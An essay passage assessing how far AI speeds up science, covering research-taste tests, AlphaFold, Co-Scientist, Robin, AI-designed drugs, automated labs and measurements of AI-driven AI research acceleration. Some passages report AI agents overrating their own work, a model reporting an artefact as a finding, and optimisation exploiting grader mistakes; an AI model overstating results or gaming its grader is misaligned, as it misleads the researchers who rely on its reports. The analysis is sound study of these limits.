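Models look strongest when they choose among experiments on an already defined problem, and weakest when they have to frame the problem themselves. People who think science needs judgement would expect this. But only the TasteVal result includes a comparison with experts, and the weakest result comes from GPT-4.1, a much older model than Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 might do much better on the astronomy test.

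A mistake that appears in several contexts is better evidence. DeepSeek preferred equations that fitted its existing data more closely, Fable 5.1 accepted small improvements without checking whether they were luck, and in Epoch's tests Astra reported a badly chosen setting as a finding. In each case the AI had a number that looked good and did not check what else could have produced it. Ji and colleagues recommend testing a model where it might fail rather than where it was fitted. Scientists learn this habit, often after embarrassing mistakes, so it may be possible to train AI to do the same.

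### Training models on tests of judgement

Developers can use a test of judgement for reinforcement learning once it has automatic scoring. Unsatz meets all three of Karpathy's conditions because its generator can produce unlimited new worlds, an agent can start each one afresh, and a program scores the result. Training on such worlds could teach models to look for experiments that would prove them wrong, but it might also teach them tricks that work only in simulations built from the same set of mathematical functions.

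Training a model on TasteVal would be much more expensive. An attempt by Opus 5.5 costs $282 on average, so 100,000 attempts would cost about $28 million. Jaffe and Sherburn think the leading laboratories may not yet be training models directly for this kind of taste. If so, the rapid progress since December 2025 is a by-product of general improvement, and deliberate training might speed it up.

Researchers have already tried to train models to choose research problems. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had received more citations. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders. Training raised one mid-sized model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's.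 On papers from 2025, published after the training data ended, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%, so the model had not simply memorised famous papers.

Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to teach a second model to propose research ideas. The second model wrote several ideas in response to a paper, the judge compared every pair, and training rewarded the ideas that won most often. This let a program grade a task that has no answer key. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) has the related goal of teaching models the taste of individual scientists.

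But citations measure attention, and scientists pay attention to whatever is already popular. A model trained this way in 1980 would probably have learned to favor papers about stomach acid. In the astronomy test, GPT-4.1's broad questions received more attention from later papers than any other method's, but those papers settled few of them. Rewarding attention would teach models to ask more questions like these, while rewarding answers could teach them to ask easy ones. Rewarding only questions that overturn an accepted belief would come closer to what Wolf wants from AI, but even the best method in the astronomy test did this with only 16 of its 125 questions, as graded by an AI judge.

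## What AI has achieved in biology, chemistry and medicine

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's specialised system for predicting protein structures, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Researchers now also use general language models to propose treatments and help design molecules, but most of the published results come from tests on cells in a laboratory dish.

### Why AI could solve protein folding

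A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in the laboratory often took years, so biologists wanted to predict it from the amino acid sequence instead. This problem suited AI unusually well. The goal was clear, because the sequence largely determines the shape, and there was plenty of data. Scientists had been adding measured structures to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and it held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2.

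CASP, the protein prediction contest, also had an agreed score. The organisers work out what percentage of a protein's amino acids the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), and take the average:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

AlphaFold 2's predictions of protein structures had a median score of 92.4 in 2020. A score of 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. A prediction scores 90 if, for example, it puts 70% of the amino acids within 1 ångström of their measured positions, 90% within 2 and all of them within 4.

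AlphaFold also uses evidence from evolution. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often occurs with a compensating mutation in the other. AlphaFold compares versions of a protein from many species, and the pairs that change together indicate which parts of the chain lie close to each other. Earlier programs used this evidence too, but much less successfully.

AlphaFold didn't avoid slow experiments, since it learned from half a century of them. Few other fields have an archive like this.

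Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, compared scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists. The AlphaFold group submitted measured structures to the Protein Data Bank at a rate 45% to 49% higher. One likely reason is that a predicted structure helps researchers interpret their X-ray data. The proteins the AlphaFold group measured also tended to be less similar to known ones.

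The effects were smaller or less consistent in work further from protein structures. Researchers who used AlphaFold published only 2.5% more papers. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite a paper that built on AlphaFold as an ordinary structural biology paper, but the researchers who used it gained no more clinical citations overall. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson can't rule out that the most productive scientists adopted the tool first. Still, these are the results one would expect if AlphaFold removed one slow step from biologists' work and left all the others.

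Another advantage of AlphaFold over general models is that it gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so biologists know when to use another method. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with the company's researchers, describes producing similarly calibrated scores for open-ended scientific reasoning as an unsolved problem.

### General models that propose treatments

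In May 2026 the journal Nature published papers on two AI scientists built from general language models, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0, and Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). All three models were more than a year old by then, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

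Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe how Google's system works. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language. One agent writes hypotheses, another criticises them, and a third sets them against each other in simulated debates. The winners gain points under the Elo system, which chess players use. If two hypotheses have ratings A and B, the first should win with probability:

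1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. Another agent rewrites and combines the leading hypotheses, and the revised versions go back into the tournament.

The ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose with computing time across 203 research goals. But the ratings are based on a language model's choices between hypotheses, so the increase may only show that the hypotheses became more likely to be chosen by a language model. Experts preferred Co-Scientist only slightly. When they ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 problems, Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random rankings would average 2.5.

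Google used its AI system Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. Cancer specialists reviewed its 30 highest-ranked suggestions and chose five to test. Three slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One was binimetinib, which had already done poorly in a trial of patients with advanced leukaemia, although Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in treatment. Another was cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that Bayer withdrew in 2001 after patients died of muscle damage.

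Google then asked for candidates that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in a laboratory. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, worked. The researchers measured the concentration that halved the growth of each type of cell, so a lower concentration means a stronger effect.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
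| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive as the TK6 cells. But two of the four leukaemia types were less sensitive than the TK6 cells, so a dose strong enough to treat those two would probably harm healthy cells first. The researchers also didn't test any of Co-Scientist's low-ranked suggestions, so it is unclear how much its ranking, or the experts' selection, improved the chance of success.

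A project on liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis, compared the AI's choices with a scientist's. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two candidate drugs, and neither helped. He also asked Co-Scientist to suggest drugs that change how cells use their genes. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three types it recommended reduced scarring. The team tested the drugs on organoids, small clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. This is encouraging, but if two of five candidates work, a random pick of three would include both three times out of ten.

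The most famous test of Co-Scientist used a question that scientists had already answered. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. In 2024, before his team published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations. The correct one, which it ranked first, was that the DNA takes tails from different viruses and uses them to enter new species. Google DeepMind says this insight would have saved the team years.

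That is plausible, but Co-Scientist had less left to work out than the story suggests. Penadés's group had already reported in 2023 that this DNA takes tails from viruses. The remaining step was to realise that the tails could come from viruses that infect other species. The team had also spent much of the decade proving the explanation, which Co-Scientist could not have done.

### What Robin did and what people did

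Robin, an AI system from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, does a larger share of the work. Besides proposing hypotheses, it analyses experimental results and uses them to choose the next experiments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the system for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and chose one to work on. A layer of cells behind the retina clears away debris from the light-sensing cells, and Robin proposed helping it clear more. It then reviewed about 400 papers and ranked 30 possible treatments. Researchers tested the top five, and a chemical called Y-27632 worked. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

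In Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold. People who analysed the same data also found a benefit, but a much smaller one, a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts have to decide which cells in a sample to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues note that even human scientists choose differently.

Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) exaggerate when they write, in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". People chose the disease and told Robin what kind of analysis to run, and its data analysis relied heavily on prompts written by specialists. Robin suggested testing whether the cells would swallow fragments of real light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads instead because those were available.

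The idea behind the treatment came from a single paper, which had shown that Y-27632 helps weak retinal cells clear debris. Robin connected this finding to a disease for which nobody had proposed such drugs. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's makers did not consider this a "move-37" moment, a reference to a move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that no expert had expected.

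The Nature version adds tests on retinal cells from human donors and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. As far as FutureHouse knows, nobody had suggested that mechanism before. But all these experiments were done on cells, and the next stage will be difficult because mice have no macula, the part of the retina that the disease damages.

FutureHouse needed two and a half months to go from the idea of Robin to a finished paper. Nature published it a year later.

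### AI-designed drugs in patients

Several drugs from more specialised AI systems have been tested in patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates that about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, which mainly tests safety, about 33% pass phase 2, which tests whether they seem to work, and 25% to 30% pass phase 3, which tests them in many more patients. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last.

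Multiplying the FDA's estimates shows how much this matters.

| Assumption | Drugs that pass all three phases, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The FDA's estimates | 6 |
| AI raises success in phase 1 to 90% | 8 |
| AI doubles success in phase 2 | 13 |

Phase 1 is probably easier for AI than phase 2 because it mainly tests whether the body tolerates a molecule. That depends mostly on the molecule's chemistry, on which companies have decades of data. Phase 2 is usually the first test of whether acting on a particular target in the body helps patients. If the target is new, no data can settle this in advance.

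In a 2023 trial, BenevolentAI's eczema treatment BEN-2293 was safe but relieved itching and inflammation no better than a placebo. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Bilodeau reports that it did not get beyond an early trial.

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has done better. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills patients within a few years. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the true effect could be much smaller. In September 2026 the company announced that the first patient had received the drug in a phase 3 trial (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

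No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the agency should decide on in early 2027. But Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and people disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug.

### What Claude contributed to drug development

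General models are now doing more of this work. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude*, describes partnerships with six organisations and the company's own research on rare childhood muscular dystrophies. A Chinese news article by 龙玥, *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, gives the main figures, all of which come from the companies involved.

Divergence Labs wants to treat food allergies by removing an antibody called IgE from immune cells. Claude produced about 35,000 designs for this in a month, with almost no help. Early screening found three that bind to IgE and 20 that remove it from the cells. Three of those 20 removed it better than the standard drug.

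At BigHat Biosciences, researchers and Claude tested about 1,010 variants of candidate drugs in ten weeks. Partway through, they returned to the raw data and changed how they measured success. The best variant bound its target more than ten times as strongly as before. This suggests that a model can help revise a measure as well as maximise it, though it is unclear from the account whether Claude or the researchers noticed that the measure needed changing.

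All of these are laboratory results. Cody Tranbarger ran a one-person company, Mithril Medicine, and used Claude to manage contracts, deliveries and experiments at 11 outside laboratories. He took one muscular dystrophy treatment from an idea to mouse experiments in less than 18 months, with encouraging early results. Anthropic has since bought the company and expects human trials to begin no earlier than the end of 2028.

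Mithril used Claude largely for administrative work, which also accounted for some of the largest time savings elsewhere. Chemists at Enveda, another partner, had been spending up to 75% of their time on documents. Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing records, found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and flagged seven more. It also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, a job that normally takes about three months. A language model can reduce delays caused by paperwork, although people who think institutions determine how fast science progresses tend to assume that AI can't.

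### What automated laboratories can do

If AI produces more ideas than people can test, laboratories could use robots to test them. *Automating the practice of science* describes several machines that already choose, run and interpret experiments in a loop. The earliest, Adam, worked out the function of yeast enzymes that nobody had matched to a gene. Its successor, Eve, found that triclosan, an ingredient in some toothpastes, might help against malaria. Each year, Wormbot-AI can test thousands of ways to lengthen worms' lives.

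Laboratory robots work best on experiments that repeat the same few steps, such as mixing liquids, heating a powder or photographing a dish. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, says that robots can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Hall, who quotes Zou in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

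Even where robots can run experiments, somebody has to interpret the results correctly. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of them was new. The software had misinterpreted X-ray patterns, often identifying a known material with randomly arranged atoms as a new one with an orderly structure.

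Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated laboratories, concedes that they are at an early stage and suit only some fields. Robots also can't speed up living things. Wormbot-AI is useful partly because the worms it studies live for only a few weeks. A similar machine for mice would take two or three years to produce each round of results.

Laboratories also need to pass on tacit knowledge. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote some of theirs into "skills", which are text files of instructions for an AI agent. This works for steps a scientist can describe, but it would not have helped the groups that put the laser's capacitor on the bench, because nobody yet knew that its position mattered.

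### A growing backlog of ideas

*Conjecture Machines* argues that AI has made hypotheses easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and several universities, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million conversations with Gemini.

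The scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall points out that the scientists came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. Google also sells these tools.

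Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) interviewed Codreanu, who said that the burden of checking was heaviest in health and the life sciences, where checking a prediction can mean running an experiment.

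Only about a quarter of the scientists surveyed said that physical experiments or data collection were their main constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering, so the backlog doesn't establish that experiments limit the pace of research. Codreanu also told Gamble that the study did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses. Scientists need more laboratories if most of the hypotheses are good, but if most are bad, they need better judgement about which to discard, and a longer list may even make their work harder.

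*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists may be using AI mainly for work that was never the slowest part of research. About half of them said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, although most also said it had made research in their field more ambitious.

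### Poor judgement, missing data or slow testing

If technical ability is enough for broad progress, AI's failures in biology, chemistry and medicine should occur mainly where data are missing. If AI lacks judgement, it should choose poor hypotheses or misread results. If experiments limit the pace of progress, most of AI's ideas should still lack a decisive test.

AI does misread results. Robin overstated the effect of the drug ripasudil, and A-Lab's software reported known materials as new. People reached different conclusions from the same data, so missing data can't have caused either error. Both systems are old, but GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake with the token budget. The published record probably understates the problem, because experts discarded most of Co-Scientist's suggestions before anyone tested them.

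The failures in patients are harder to blame on AI's judgement. Companies without AI also choose the wrong targets, and the FDA estimates that two-thirds of all drugs that enter phase 2 go no further. Nobody knew whether BEN-2293 had the right target until the trial provided the data.

Other gaps in the data would be easier to fill. Gottweis and colleagues say that Co-Scientist can use only open-access papers and has little access to reports of failed experiments. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the Robin paper also calls for better access to negative and unpublished results. Publishers and laboratories could make these papers and results available without any improvement in AI.

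Slow testing is the main reason AI has so much less to show in medicine than in mathematics. Most of the ideas described here have not failed. Ripasudil, KIRA6 and the liver drugs may all work, but finding out will take years of experiments on animals and patients. Insilico chose the molecule that became rentosertib in early 2021, after about 18 months of work, and has been testing it since. If AI had designed the drug instantly, the company would have saved at most 18 months out of seven years and would still be waiting for the results of phase 3.

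## Whether technical AI can close its own gaps by improving AI

AI researchers don't have to wait for patients or mice. They write code, train a model and measure how well it does, often within a few days, so their work suits today's models better than most sciences do. Some people therefore expect AI's weaknesses to be temporary. They argue in four steps:

1. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments with measurable results.
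2. AI is already good at both.
3. AI can therefore speed up the development of its successors.
4. Faster development will give those successors the abilities that today's models lack, including judgement.

If AI that excels mainly at technical problems can improve AI, and this eventually produces AI with good judgement, then technical skill is enough for broad scientific progress even if science needs judgement. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, mentions economic models in which the process compresses many years of progress into months.

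The last step is the most open to doubt. A process that keeps whatever scores well on easy-to-run tests will improve the abilities those tests measure. It isn't obvious why the process would also improve research taste, for which nobody has such a test. Defenders of the argument can point to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can easily measure prediction errors, and reducing them has made models better at many tasks that nobody was testing at the time.

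### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes AI research as a chain of tasks. Researchers think of an improvement, write tests for it, build software to try it at scale, catch bugs, and add the ideas that work to a main training run. A failure at any point can delay everything else.

OpenAI has reported that it met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, evidently takes the prospect seriously, since he called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

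People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a tiny share. That share could be small even if the agents plan well, because a plan is much shorter than a program and researchers may enjoy making the plans themselves.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at researchers' requests. The classifier grouped tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and assessed whether the agent had completed them. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed many that depend most on judgement. Even among the successful tasks in the group estimated to take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

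OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November, used an updated method and estimated how often agents finished delegated tasks without human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results.

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
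| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied greatly by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The low figure is surprising, because a program can check whether such code gives correct answers and measure how fast it runs. The software may be too large, or too expensive to test under realistic conditions, for these automatic checks to help much.

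These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, and monitoring made up 20% of the tasks, the agents would succeed about 36% of the time. If monitoring rose to 60%, they would succeed 57% of the time without having improved at all. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The trend could also understate the agents' improvement, because people who trust an agent tend to give it harder work.

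OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", meaning large amounts of poor work. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the first stage of GPT-6.2 Astra's training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. The company itself concluded that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

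### Whether AI development is speeding up

The best evidence that agents make AI improve faster, rather than just doing a lot of work, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff, and METR concluded that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. On an index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup.

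Outsiders can't check the main reasons for this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the result unsurprising, but concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models. METR also had no similar company without AI assistance to use as a comparison, so it can't rule out other causes.

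Anthropic's measurements suggest that AI's role in its AI research has grown quickly. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the share of this research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this measure, which is a weakness because AI agents tend to overrate their own work.

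Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its AI development. In October it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory credited to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

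Both accounts could be true. If improvements become harder to find as a field advances, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace. AI would then contribute a lot to recent gains without speeding up progress. The article also links AI's help to a faster release schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October statement is better evidence about acceleration because the laboratory based it on a measurement, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave his impression of the causes.

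### How much computing power limits the loop

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so an AI that produces ideas ten times as fast may have to wait for chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works out what METR's result would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra starts from the fact that models improve both because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four and computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so researchers would have to find improvements three times as fast. She allows for uncertainty by using a range of two to three times.

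Finding better methods also takes both research work, L, and computing power for experiments, C. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important:

speed of finding improvements = √(L × C)

If C stays the same, finding improvements two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much research work. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so she raises her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

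The square root is the most important assumption in this calculation. It corresponds to a ρ close to zero in the economists' formula for how easily thinking can replace experiments. If ρ were −1, even unlimited research work could only double the speed of finding improvements, so a threefold increase would be impossible. METR's result therefore counts against the most pessimistic estimates of ρ, at least for AI research, unless Anthropic also expanded its computing power for experiments unusually fast. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks too.

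OpenAI's figures give more reason to think that computing power matters. In August the company restricted work on Astra-class models for safety reasons, and the computing power used for one type of training on them fell by 59% in a week. Other uses of the chips quickly offset about 85% of the drop, so researchers evidently had experiments waiting.

A LessWrong reader argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's November report should make people doubt METR's conclusion about Anthropic. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, and OpenAI's charts show about eight times as much code per contributor as before. But the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off.

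Kwa, a METR researcher, argues from Amdahl's law that a researcher who spends half her time writing code could finish at most twice as many projects even if coding became instant, so she would need only twice as much code. If she produces eight times as much, either AI has also sped up her other work or she is now producing code that wasn't worth writing before. The flat number of experiments makes the second explanation more likely at OpenAI, although each experiment may also have become more complicated.

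A survey in the same report suggests a smaller speed-up. The median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. If that is the most they would give up, they think 60 people with agents can do about as much as 100 without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below the twelvefold estimate from Anthropic's staff. The survey question was hypothetical, though, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues whatever the agents can do. The researchers would give up only 30% of their computing power to keep the agents, which suggests that they consider chips scarcer than people.

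Developers may be able to reduce the computing bottleneck without building more data centres, because Claude Opus 5.5's success in TasteVal suggests that AI is learning to choose experiments that need less computing power. But those experiments had clear scores, so the result doesn't show that using AI to improve AI will produce judgement about questions without clear scores.

### Progress that is hard to measure

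*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update on public models. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon has been doubling every four months.

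That pace makes the measure labor-intensive to maintain. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). A horizon of eight hours would reach 64 hours after a year of doubling every four months. Having three people attempt each of 100 tasks of that length would take 19,200 hours, or almost ten working years. Longer tasks also tend to be more open-ended, so experts may disagree about whether an attempt succeeded.

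The update added longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which is METR's speciality, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, but they test the abilities that the loop is supposed to supply. Sayash Kapoor, who expects institutions to determine how quickly AI has its effects, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised.

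Epoch AI also looked for acceleration in public benchmark results and found it in three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up. Progress on WeirdML, in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems, had not accelerated, possibly because the models worked without external tools, a set-up that recent training had not focused on. Epoch could also have missed a real change because it had only about a year of older data for comparison.

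OpenAI's latest models allow a rough check on whether AI-assisted development improves judgement. Codex contributed to the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's office tasks. The best Claude model did improve, but the gain could have come from AI-led research or equally from people supplying better examples of office work.

### Training without a cheap test

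Besides relying on general progress, developers can try to improve models' judgement by making it easier to grade, for example with rubrics like those Epoch wrote for its office tasks. A model may be able to check each requirement in a rubric even if it couldn't have written a good answer itself.

In a December 2025 paper, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues did this for research plans. They used AI to extract a goal from each of many published papers, along with a rubric for grading plans to reach it. A model then trained by writing plans, which a frozen copy of it graded with the rubrics. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals, and approved of 84% of the rubrics' requirements. Ratings by other AI models suggest the method also worked in medicine, although nobody carried out the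 plans.

This goes beyond checkable tasks, since a research plan has no single correct answer. But people had chosen the goals and written the papers that the rubrics came from. A plan that improved on the original paper in a way its authors never thought of would get no credit for the improvement. The experts also compared the model only with its earlier version, so their preference doesn't show that it plans as well as a scientist.

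Model graders have a further weakness, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured in 2022. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller graders to imitate it. They then generated many answers to each prompt, kept the one that a small grader liked best, and asked the large model how good that answer really was. Its score followed a curve of this form:

true quality = d(α − βd)

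Here d measures how strongly the small grader's choices have changed the answers, and α and β are positive constants. Quality rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls, because further selection mostly finds answers that exploit the grader's mistakes. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger graders had a smaller β, so developers could improve the answers further before quality fell.

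Grading proofs in Lean avoids this problem, but progress on open-ended work depends on how accurate the graders are, and the current evidence isn't encouraging. Models did worse than people on METR's philosophy task, and on freelance projects an AI judge accepted almost three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did. Better models should be better graders, so each generation could help train a more capable one. This would improve judgement too, but only as long as the graders improve at least as fast as the models learn to fool them.

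Human ratings can correct a grader's mistakes, but they are slow. If an expert needed an hour to assess each AI-designed evaluation, 100,000 attempts would take about 50 working years. Developers would also have to decide what to reward when every attempt fails, as happened with METR's task. They could give partial credit for a clear question or a program that runs, but models already tend to meet requirements like these, so this wouldn't teach them to choose a better question.

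AI laboratories have a more readily available source of human judgement in their own records. Each time an OpenAI researcher stops an agent and redirects it, the company gets an example of what the agent should have noticed. Thousands of these corrections could teach a model much about AI research, including things no researcher has written down. An ecologist's decisions in a forest leave no comparable record, so AI may acquire judgement about AI research well before it does so in most other fields.

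## Whether people can supply the missing judgement

Scientists could supply the judgement AI lacks by choosing the questions and assessing the results, while AI does the technical work. This challenges the third premise of the sceptical argument, that nothing can stand in for that judgement. Some of AI's best results came this way. Alpöge, for example, chose the Riemann hypothesis himself and steered Claude towards an idea that worked. The arrangement would fail if scientists had too little time to judge what AI produces, judged it badly, or gradually lost the ability to judge it.

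### Dividing the work between scientists and AI

Mark Braverman of Princeton University thinks human judgement becomes more important when proofs are easy to produce. Mathematicians used to judge the value of most results by their difficulty, so a result mattered if it overcame a famous obstacle. Now that machines can overcome such obstacles, Braverman argues, mathematicians must decide openly which questions deserve attention, and should feel free to value proofs less as they become easier. AI can help them explore the options, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to us".

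He is right about values, but the judgement sceptics say AI lacks is mostly about facts. Doctors in 1979 already agreed that curing ulcers mattered. Most failed to see that bacteria might be the cause, and thinking harder about their values would not have helped.

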